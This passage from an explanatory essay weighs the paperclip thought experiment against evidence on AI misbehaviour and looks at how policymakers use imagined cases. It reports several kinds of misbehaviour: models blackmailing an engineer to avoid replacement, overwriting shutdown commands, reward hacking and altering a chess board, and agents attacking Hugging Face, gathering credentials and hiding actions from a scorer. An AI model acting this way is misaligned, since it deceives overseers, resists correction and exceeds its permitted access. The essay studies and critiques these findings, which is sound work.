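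Models that learn to cheat in one setting can also cheat in others. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two openly available models on coding tasks that contained loopholes. Both models reliably learned to use the loopholes, then cheated in new environments with a different structure. One model often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning.

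It is less clear whether models that learn to cheat also misbehave in other ways. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that models which had learned to cheat on the company's coding tasks also misbehaved on unrelated ones. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed this up at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reports some of the same effect outside Anthropic's own training. Yudelson and Ivanov produced the cheating without the worst of the misbehaviour. A model that cheats may therefore have no more serious faults, though a developer would be unwise to assume so.

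None of this shows that the models have reward as a final goal. A discussion on turntrout, the website of Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, describes what people have observed so far as "basically pure specification gaming". It also points out that different motives can produce identical behaviour. Even a model that writes about getting a higher reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in its training text.

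### The paperclip question, put to a model

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, had a language model recall 824 works, mostly science fiction with some scientific books, and turn the decisions that robots and AIs make in them into 9,056 questions with good and bad answers. One question puts the thought experiment to a model almost directly. The model has to decide what to do as an AI that humans built to optimise paperclip production and that could convert all atoms, including those in human bodies, into paperclips.

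The published example has seven possible answers. Google's Gemini, using a list of ethical rules that the researchers call a constitution, rejected the two that put paperclips above everything else. It accepted the other five, which include stopping to ask the creators for guidance and finding production methods that hurt nobody. The human raters had judged all seven the same way.

On the full set of 264 answers that people had labelled, the model agreed with the human labels 79.4% of the time without a constitution and 95.8% with one. The fictional machines' decisions matched human judgment only 21.2% of the time. Adding a prompt designed to push the model towards bad choices reduced agreement to 23.3% without a constitution, but only to 92.3% with one.

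These results count against the idea that a machine would turn people into paperclips because it had misunderstood the request. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky never relied on a misunderstanding, since their machine could understand the objection and carry on anyway. The paperclip machine might pass a question-and-answer test, because such a test measures whether a model recognises the acceptable answer.

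The test is also easier than the situation it describes. The question mentions that the atoms include people, whereas in a real task the harm might be a side effect that nobody has pointed out. The paperclip story is famous, so the model's training data probably included people's opinions of it. Choosing among written answers also takes only a moment, while the worrying cases involve a system that has worked on a target for hours and found that the permitted methods are failing. To learn about those cases, researchers have to give models tasks to carry out.

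### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known test is a set of experiments on "agentic misalignment" that Anthropic published in 2025. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* (Nolan, 2025) describes the original version. The researchers placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and let it read the company's emails, from which it learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. They designed the scenario so that its only real options were to accept replacement or threaten to expose the engineer. In most runs it chose blackmail.

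Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies in simulated scenarios. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme version, the models could cancel an emergency alert and so leave a company executive to die. Most models cancelled it when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans. Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived".

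On the surface, this resembles Russell's coffee robot, and other experiments look similar. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which researchers told models to shut themselves down partway through a series of maths problems. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. In another, models playing chess against a very strong program occasionally altered the board, especially after being told that they could not win by normal play. At least one report also describes a model that tailored its answers to influence its own retraining, which resembles Bostrom's prediction that a machine would protect its goals.

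Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, do not think such results establish much. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers lived with their chimpanzees, wrote down the most impressive signs and rarely asked how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace eventually recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

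On this view, AI researchers may be prompting their models too. In one experiment, researchers told the model that nothing else mattered and that it should achieve its goal "at all costs". If it then disables a safeguard, it may simply be following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish between a capability, what a system can do, and a propensity, what it tends to do unasked. They want proper control conditions, fewer anecdotes, and a clear statement beforehand of what would count as evidence. They say they want this because they take the risk seriously.

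Anthropic's researchers had conceded part of the objection in advance when they wrote that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real workplaces usually offer other options. The forum post *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* replies that the experiments were meant to show that a behaviour can occur and under which conditions, not that it is typical. The post suggests that researchers should also measure how much effort it takes to produce the behaviour.

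This reply is right, within limits, and it also restricts what anyone should conclude from the 96%, which is the chance of blackmail once the model is already in the scenario. Suppose, for illustration, that a comparable situation arises in one of every ten million working sessions. The chance of blackmail in any given session is then slightly under one in ten million, but if people run a billion sessions a day, it happens about 96 times a day. Nobody has a good estimate of how often such situations arise, so the experiments alone don't justify either alarm or reassurance about everyday use.

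Anthropic's research blog has since described a follow-up search for failures in simulated deployments where mistakes would plausibly do damage. The failures included altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was standing in for someone else. Although these failures still come from simulations, they are less dramatic than blackmail and much more like things that could go wrong in an office, so they are harder to dismiss as products of an absurd plot.

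Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail complicates the comparison with the coffee robot. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that the company believes the original cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. If so, the models were at least partly imitating a familiar character. That would also be dangerous, but it differs from the mechanism Omohundro described, in which any competent planner works out for itself that it has to stay on. The internet text presumably included stories about misaligned machines, so the thought experiments may have contributed a little to the behaviour that people now cite as evidence for them.

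According to the same report, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has passed the blackmail test without a failure. This is evidence against the idea that self-preservation inevitably grows with capability. It is weaker evidence that the models would behave well in an unfamiliar situation, because a developer can train a model to pass a well-known test.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

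In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking an isolated test of their abilities attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to do better on the test. The incident is more informative than the staged experiments in one respect, because nobody had designed the situation to see whether the agents would misbehave.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the incident, thinks it went well beyond ordinary cheating. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, she said the agents did many things for "broad, opportunistic, instrumental convergence-type reasons". They sought better infrastructure and more general capabilities because these might be useful, often without a specific account of how an action would raise their score. She also said these agents pursued projects for about five days, whereas typical cheating a year earlier had played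 out over minutes.

The investigation gives her reading some support. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had an AI system tag the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. It could tag an agent with more than one motive. It tagged 97 agents as interested in the program that scored the test, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, 44 in exploring for whatever they might find, and 21 in helping other agents. The investigators did not have time to check the tags in detail, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

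When the same system assigned each agent one primary motive, it assigned understanding the scorer to about 60 agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records to about 30. Resources were therefore a common interest but seldom the main one. This pattern is expected of an instrumental goal, although a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts.

A rival reading is that this was only reward hacking on a large scale. ndurner, writing in July before the investigation came out, relays the argument that the agents pursued only the goal OpenAI had set, a good test result, but did so in the wrong way. The researcher Herbie Bradley argued that such a case does not imply the more dangerous properties of instrumental convergence, and ndurner adds that the agents showed no sign of protecting their goals and did not resist containment. According to ndurner's summary, Heidy Khlaaf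 of the AI Now Institute objected to calling the agents "rogue" because the word credits them with a will of their own, when the causes were bad incentives and a test environment still connected to a network.

The later findings make it hard to maintain that the agents sought no resources. The other half of the rival reading has held up better. Cotra herself said that the agents barely thought about people, and most of their concealment was aimed at an automated scorer. She suspects that this was only because of what they happened to have read about the test, and that they might have tried to deceive people if they had expected people to do the checking. Her worry is reasonable, but it is about what the agents might have done under different conditions.

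The distinction between ends and means is also less reassuring than it sounds, because in the popular version of the paperclip story, the machine pursues exactly the goal its owner gave it and goes wrong only in its methods. Astral Codex Ten makes this point in response to people who said that the OpenAI agents were just doing as they were told. The incident was reward hacking, which is the kind of failure the story describes.

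Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined it anyway. A test like SciFi-Benchmark cannot detect this gap between judgement and action. Some agents also risked failing their own task so that others could learn something useful. Neither the chess robot nor the coffee robot would do that, since each pursues only its own task. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, suggested that training might have rewarded agents for the success of a group. If so, people who look only for machines that guard their own survival may miss a group whose members are expendable.

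### The Riemann hypothesis, without the supercomputers

Minsky's thought experiment has now been tested almost directly. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, when Claude got far ahead of him. There are no reports that Claude took over anyone's computers to do it.

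On a crude reading of Minsky's story, any sufficiently capable AI working on a sufficiently hard problem will try to take over the world's computing power. If that were true, an AI would be very unlikely to produce the proof without attempting such a takeover, so the fact that one did is strong evidence against that reading. The proof also shows that a problem's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to how many resources a machine needs to solve it.

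The more careful claim applies only under certain conditions. Minsky's machine concludes that it needs more computing power, can get it without permission, and cares about nothing except the proof. In the actual case, Anthropic supplied enough computing power, a mathematician directed the work, and the model had been through training meant to make it respect people's wishes. Somebody who believed the careful claim would also have expected the proof to go without incident, so the result should hardly change their mind. But the result doesn't confirm the claim either, because it didn't test what an unconstrained agent would do if it ran short of computing power.

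The Hugging Face agents came closer to running short of means. Cotra says the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its problems were accidentally impossible to solve within the rules, and that most of the agents involved were given such problems. She thinks this explains their behaviour better than the test's focus on hacking does, partly because OpenAI described a similar breakout during a biology task for which the agent lacked a working tool. As the conditional claim predicts, these agents went looking for more means, whereas the model that proved a theorem already had enough and took nothing. But the models, their training and their supervision also differed, and the investigators could not rerun the test with solvable problems.

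### How language models differ from the imagined maximiser

Language models now do several things that the parable describes. They exploit the gap between an objective and its purpose, carry on when they recognise that they are breaking the rules, and in at least one serious incident gathered resources in case they became useful later. The evidence that they try to avoid replacement comes mainly from staged experiments, and Anthropic's later models no longer do this in the best-known experiment. No known system has pursued one unlimited goal at the expense of everything else, and people stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

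Unlike the imagined maximiser, a language model does not judge every action by a single score. It begins by learning to imitate human text, which is why the agents reasoned about teams, fairness and sacrifice, and the same model that breaks into a company's servers can also write poetry or give somebody advice about their mother. According to Astral Codex Ten, later training adds goals at several levels: the model tries to succeed at the task in front of it, repeats whatever helped it succeed before, and seeks capabilities that make success more likely in general. GPT-5.1's calculator habit is an example of repeating what helped before, and it is hard to describe as maximising anything.

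This mixture is better than a paperclip machine in some ways, but it is also harder to predict in some ways. A designer could read the paperclip machine's objective and work out where it leads. The objective that guides a language model's behaviour is spread across everything the model learned in training, and which part applies may depend on the situation.

The mixture can also change. An AI Frontiers essay said in May 2025 that it was hard to imagine a current model neurotically recounting its user's paperclips, since models did not seem to maximise anything. It also warned that the newer reasoning models learn in a way that resembles AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies that can look alien to human players. Events over the following year fit the warning better than the reassurance. Cotra adds that companies have a reason to keep the persistence that caused the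 trouble, because a model that tried hard only during training would be useless to customers. Customers pay for systems that keep working when a task gets difficult, as the agents in July 2026 did.

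## What can an imagined case tell a policymaker, and how can it mislead?

Tests and incidents show only how existing systems behave. A government writing rules for future systems has to reason partly from imagined cases, so it needs to know what those cases can establish.

An imagined case is most useful against the claim that something can't happen, because one coherent example refutes it. Anyone who thinks a machine would resist shutdown only if it had a survival instinct has to explain what is wrong with Russell's coffee robot. A case can also isolate one cause, as the Riemann story does by ruling out a careless request. Working through the details often exposes an unnoticed assumption, such as the belief that a small target keeps a machine's behavior modest. That belief fails once somebody imagines the machine endlessly recounting its paperclips.

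Governments can't guard against every possible bad outcome, so somebody has to estimate how likely a given one is. Policymakers also have to know the mechanism behind it, because a rule about badly written objectives does nothing about a fault that arises in training. And they need some reason to think that a particular rule would interrupt that mechanism without unacceptable drawbacks. A sound thought experiment may supply none of this, and people who forget that can mistake an imagined case for an empirical finding.

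### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain. According to the society's summary, as reported by Air Force Times, he described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator having the final say on each strike. The drone had learned that destroying the sites was the preferred result, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. After the trainers taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

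The story spread widely on social media, and some news outlets repeated it. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) traces one popular version to a tweet with a screenshot of the society's summary. The tweet stated as fact that the Air Force had trained the drone. Experts in defence and AI told the BBC they were very sceptical.

On 2 June, an Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, said that the service had run no such simulation and that Hamilton had described a thought experiment. The society added a notice the same day, saying that Hamilton admitted to having misspoken and that the thought experiment came from outside the military, though Full Fact had no details of who devised it. Hamilton said, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", and still considered the outcome plausible.

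Suppose the drone gets 10 points for destroying a missile site, loses 50 for killing its operator, and gets nothing for hitting the tower. It then scores 0 if it obeys a veto and 10 if it cuts off the operator before the strike. Hamilton had a point, since nobody has to run a simulation to see that this scoring rule rewards sabotage. But the Air Force would have learned several things from a real simulation that it can't learn from arithmetic, such as whether a drone trained by ordinary methods would ever discover the trick, how often, and whether it would try it against its own side's equipment. Anyone who became more worried because they believed the Air Force had observed all this should have become less worried after the correction.

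The story also assumes that the drone may fire when it receives no signal, since otherwise destroying the tower wouldn't help it. If its weapons stayed locked until it received an order to fire, killing the operator or destroying the tower would leave it unable to score any points. A cleverer drone might forge the order, so the lock would also need secure codes. A defence ministry could write the rule "no signal means no strike" into a contract and test it, and the rule follows just as well from the hypothetical version of the story as from the one reported as real. The false report mainly added fear, within days of an open letter in which technology executives warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

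### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

Details such as a colonel, a missile site and a tower make a story easier to picture, but the story can never be more probable with them than without them, because each detail is one more thing that has to be true.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how readily people judge a description more likely to be true when it includes an extra detail. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken 31-year-old woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. In one version of the experiment, 85% of respondents thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

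Professional forecasters have also judged a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader event that includes it. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be broken off. The typical estimate was 0.14% for a break and 0.47% for a break and an invasion, even though a break could also have happened without an invasion. The forecasters presumably found a break easier to imagine once they were given a reason for it.

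Stories about misaligned AI are open to the same mistake. Imagine one with six steps. A company builds a very capable planner, training gives it a bad goal, the tests miss this, the company deploys it anyway, it gathers enough resources to be dangerous, and people fail to stop it. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Then the chance of the whole story is

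0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

or about 26%. A reader who found every step likely could easily come away thinking that the ending was likely too.

Multiplication can also mislead in the other direction, because a sceptic can make almost any outcome look improbable by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a cautious-sounding probability. If the right figure for each of the six steps were 95%, the ending would have about a 74% chance, compared with about 26% if each were 80%. It is hard to judge intuitively whether a step deserves 80% or 95%, and harder still to justify the choice.

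People who worry about existential risk also reply that a story describes only one route to an outcome that many others may lead to. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) illustrate this in *Extinction Risks from AI* with a power-hungry robot whose owners have told it to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could talk a human into carrying out its plans, or build a helper that nobody had forbidden to leave. It could rub out the chalk, or damage its own cameras so that it no longer saw the circle. It might also find a trick its owners had never thought of. Blocking one of these routes does little good if the others stay open.

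If three independent routes each had a 26% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one did would be about 60%, but routes are rarely independent. Suppose all three share their first three steps and differ only in the last three. The shared steps have a 51% chance of happening together, so the total can't rise above 51% however many routes there are, and with three it is about 45%. The argument that Kovarik and colleagues set out has this structure. Its routes share the earlier stages, in which people fail to specify their values and the machine gains by tearing up its surroundings, and differ only in the last stage, where the machine gets around its restrictions. A policymaker should therefore look hardest at the steps that every route shares, since a rule that blocked one of those steps would block every route.

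The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to put numbers on such an argument, in a 2021 report called *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith estimated the probability of six premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% |
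| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Systems that avoid harmful power-seeking are much harder to build than attractive ones that do not | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10%, which suggests how uncertain the individual numbers were. They are one careful person's judgements, and there is no set of past cases to check them against.

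The breakdown is still more useful than the total, because it shows which premises new evidence affects. Someone who thinks the systems of 2026 have already settled the first two premises can set both to 100%, which gives a total of about 10% if the rest stay the same. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis bears on the first premise and hardly at all on the fifth, while the Hugging Face attack bears mostly on the third and fourth. A minister who hears only "5%" or "10%" can't tell which premises the evidence affects, or which one a proposed rule is supposed to make less likely.

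### Models that leave the danger out

Kovarik and colleagues doubt that it will be easy to replace these guesses with a formal model, and their reasons also apply to simple stories. They examine the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a machine pursued it far enough. They call it Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but ask what a model would have to contain to be informative about it.

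In their example, Alice has pointed a rocket straight at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still may be simple and easy to solve, but it can't help settle the disagreement because it omits the motion Bob is worried about.

A model of extinction needs more ingredients. Things that matter to people, such as happiness or harm, can't be basic elements of the model. If the machine has one button for "help" and another for "harm", the model leaves out the difficulty of defining them. The machine must be able to take apart almost anything in its surroundings for resources. Some outcome has to represent human extinction, which rules out most video games. The model must also include at least one way around restrictions, such as other agents the machine can influence, the ability to copy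 itself, safeguards that are physically part of its world, or facts its designers don't know. Finally, the model's builder must at least try to make it resemble reality.

A rigorous proof also requires experts to work out the machine's best strategy and show that it is the best. This conflicts with the need to include every ingredient, because simple puzzles and some forms of poker are solvable but leave out most of them, while the real world has them all and nobody can solve it. Turner's theorem on power-seeking, for example, treats shutdown as a ready-made state in a fully visible world and includes no people whom the machine could harm. Experiments are the obvious alternative to theory, but they may require building the systems whose safety is in doubt. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that existing scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it is real.

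They show that each ingredient makes a model more complicated, but they do not prove that every adequate model is unsolvable. The limit on what can be solved may also have moved since 2024, now that AI systems help to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. But a proof still needs a well-defined problem, and they also argue that human values are hard to define.

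The paper doesn't justify panic or complacency. A toy model's outcome, whether safe or disastrous, is weak evidence if the model allowed no other outcome. If the whole hypothesis can't be tested, a government can't reasonably demand proof of it before acting or treat the lack of a refutation as support. Kovarik and colleagues allow that researchers might split the problem into parts and study those separately. Laboratories already test one such part, whether a system tampers with its off switch.

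### What car regulators did with the trolley problem

Regulators have already had to decide what to do with one famous thought experiment, the trolley problem. In the philosopher Philippa Foot's original version, a trolley's brakes fail, and the driver can either stay on a track where the trolley will kill five workmen or steer onto another where it will kill one. Most people think the driver may steer onto the other track, but that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. The philosophical problem is to explain the difference.

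From about 2015, journalists began to apply such cases to self-driving cars. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) traces the resulting "hype cycle" through headlines, from the *Washington Post*'s "creepy trolley problem" to a 2019 report that experts thought trolley dilemmas should not influence policy. At its height, researchers used an online survey called the Moral Machine to ask millions of people whether a car should, for example, kill three grandfathers or four toddlers. The answers varied between countries. Researchers at the same laboratory found that people wanted other people's cars to minimise total harm but their own car to protect them.

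Roff's (2018) Brookings Institution paper, *The folly of trolleys*, argued that trolley cases drew attention away from how self-driving cars work. A self-driving car never has certain information about its surroundings. It keeps a set of probabilities, chooses the action with the best expected reward, observes the result, updates the probabilities and repeats this many times. Engineers call this a partially observed Markov decision process. The car never faces two tracks and two known death tolls. It also couldn't learn to handle trolley cases without practising them hundreds or thousands of times, and somebody would first have to specify which answers were right. Roff wanted people to examine the objectives that engineers choose for the car, which affect every journey.

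The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued similarly that mundane situations, such as approaching a crosswalk, raise the hard questions and that extreme ones are a distraction. How much a car should slow down when somebody is standing near the kerb affects safety, journey times and everyone who uses the street, so a city has to reach some agreement about it. Himmelreich also thinks that real trolley cases would be rare, because a car moving too fast to avoid a crash probably also has too little control to determine whom it hits. At lower speeds, it could usually avoid hitting anyone.

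The early accidents support these critics. Better answers to the trolley problem would not have prevented the 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a white truck that its sensors had failed to distinguish from the bright sky, killing the person in the car.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replied that a case can be relevant without ever happening. Physicists use the ideal gas law, which describes particles that take up no space, although no such gas exists. A trolley case likewise simplifies a decision so that one morally relevant feature stands out. Keeling uses this method against the proposal that a car's main safety goal should be to avoid harm. In one case, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could brake, in which case the crowd dies, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the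 rider but saving everybody else. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Most people would probably hesitate, which suggests that it also matters whether the car does the harm or merely allows it.

Keeling also answers Roff's point about uncertainty. Although the stark choice between two harms is unrealistic, cars do have to trade one person's risk against another's. Suppose a car estimates a 1% chance that a pedestrian will step out. Braking hard would protect the pedestrian but carries a 5% chance that the vehicle behind will hit the car and injure its passenger. Braking hard is better only if hitting the pedestrian would be more than five times as bad as injuring the passenger. Sensors and crash records can supply the percentages, but somebody has to decide how the two harms compare, and imagined cases are one way to think about that.

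The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Trolley cases are useless for estimating what will happen on a road, as the critics say, but Keeling is right that this was never their purpose. Nyholm, who had earlier stressed the differences between trolley cases and real crashes, now thinks the comparison is useful even where it fails, because working out why it fails is a good way to see what matters.

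German regulators drew less on the trolley debate than on other sources. In *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a panel appointed by the transport minister said designers should first try to prevent dilemmas, using sensors, brakes, defensive driving and even the road itself. The panel thought nobody could program a car to resolve a genuine choice between lives in an ethically unquestionable way, but it did rule out some answers. A car must not distinguish between people by age, gender or physical or mental condition, and it must not offset victims against one another. The panel also said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against offsetting victims.

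Parliament adopted the part that was easiest to agree on. According to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2021), the German law of July 2021 requires a driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The manufacturer must certify that the vehicle complies, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority checks. This concrete rule does not settle in general whether a car may kill one person to save five, the question that made the trolley problem famous. A decree in 2022 added that a car may not put its occupants' lives ahead of other people's, after a Mercedes representative had suggested that the company's cars would do so. Kirchmair, in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, notes that the European Union followed Germany with its own regulation in August 2022.

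Britain has taken a more mundane approach. In June 2026 the government opened a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on the standard self-driving vehicles must meet before using public roads. The proposed benchmark is a careful and competent human driver. Its five main themes are vehicle control, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to conditions. None of these is about choosing whom to hit. According to the law firm CMS, the draft contains ten principles.

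The trolley problem therefore seems to have done some good and little lasting harm, at least in these countries. It helped to prompt a few prohibitions, while most of the other rules came from ordinary engineering. The paperclip machine might have a similarly limited use for AI regulators, in helping them check which safeguards they take for granted. But car regulators could use data from frequent small accidents to correct a misleading thought experiment. The British consultation, for example, could cite a study of 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. Nobody can collect statistics on human extinction, so a misleading thought experiment about it could survive for much longer.

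### Do dated scenarios repair the parable?

Some researchers have tried to improve on the parable by writing detailed scenarios. The most widely read is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with the blogger Scott Alexander and three other co-authors. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and China steals one of its models. In late 2027, researchers find signs that the company's newest system is working against them, and a small committee must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using it, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and rebuilds the system more safely, and humanity survives, but a very small group holds a great deal of power.

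This scenario avoids several faults of the paperclip story. The bad goal comes from training rather than a foolish instruction, named actors make the decisions, and a reader can see when a rule might have changed the result. Because the scenario gives dates, it can also turn out to be wrong, which the paperclip story cannot.

But the repairs make the conjunction problem worse. A story with 20 events, each 90% likely given the earlier ones, has only a 12% chance of happening as written, and *AI 2027* has many more than 20. Kokotajlo and his coauthors did not expect every detail to come true, and he already thought 2028 a better central guess when the scenario came out. A missed date is therefore weak evidence about whether the general warning is right. The same flexibility makes the warning harder to refute, so readers would do better to ask which events the ending depends on.

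In a May 2025 interview, the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could slow AI down if it had to, Vance was unsure, because China might not slow down too. The race with China is one of the main causes of disaster in the scenario, but a reader can also take it as a reason not to slow down. The interview is evidence that the scenario reached the White House, but not that it changed a decision there.

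Governments have written scenarios of their own, usually several at once. Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science published *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which included five scenarios for 2030. They differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it and how safe it is, and in one of them AI falls short of expectations. A set of scenarios partly offsets the vividness of any one of them, because officials can ask whether a policy would still make sense if AI stalled. The office did not claim that the five were equally likely or that they covered every possibility. It found too little evidence to rule out existential risk, and reported that many experts considered it very unlikely, with few plausible routes. The paper gave the summit's participants something to discuss, but it is difficult to trace any particular rule to it.

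Tabletop exercises go further by having people make the decisions. Players act as ministers, company heads or rival governments and respond to events set by an organiser. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising. They saw races between developers repeatedly destabilise the game, and agreements between countries come under strain. An exercise like this can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to act, which a story about a paperclip-making AI would not. It is much weaker evidence about AI itself, because the organisers decide what the imaginary systems can do, and players will find racing dangerous if the rules make it so.

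The clearest case of an exercise contributing to official work concerns a more ordinary threat than misaligned AI. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought together more than 50 specialists from governments and companies to practise responding to a security incident involving an AI system. It held a second exercise that September and used both to develop a voluntary playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents. The playbook deals much more with attacks on AI systems than with systems that act against their owners. But the participants had practised a task they might have to perform, and they could see which information they lacked.

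## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction claim is that talk of existential risk takes attention away from present harms. An official who spends an afternoon discussing a machine takeover can't spend it on wrongful arrests, and critics argue that such trade-offs add up. When they began to press the claim in 2023, almost nobody on either side had data. Researchers have since gathered some, but it is much more informative about the public's worries than about the actions of newsrooms, funders and legislatures.

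### From the pause letter to September 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors. The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but complained of hype that "steers the discourse" towards imagined digital minds, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*,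 said that a focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

That June, the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) recounts that they also compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. Bender and Alex Hanna gave the fullest list of what they thought people were neglecting in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, including wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, deepfake pornography, and management software that underpays workers. They accused corporate laboratories of producing research papers that misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Bender was still making the argument in May 2026, when she told the BBC that companies were in effect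 saying "look over here" while they damaged the environment and exploited workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

The debate resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX then called for slower development. Three critics responded within days, and their complaints differ more than their headlines do.

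Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that tech executives' talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid discussing known harms, whatever they privately believe. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that AI carries many real risks but thought a decade of warnings of extinction had mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful.

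Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thought Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. He was more troubled by journalists who didn't ask where Hubinger's 10% came from, and by stories that misplaced responsibility. Like Heidy Khlaaf, he objected to reports that a model had "gone rogue" in the Hugging Face attack. He cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards. This kind of distraction can happen within the coverage of a single event, when people discussing a real and present harm focus on the machine's motives instead of the company's security.

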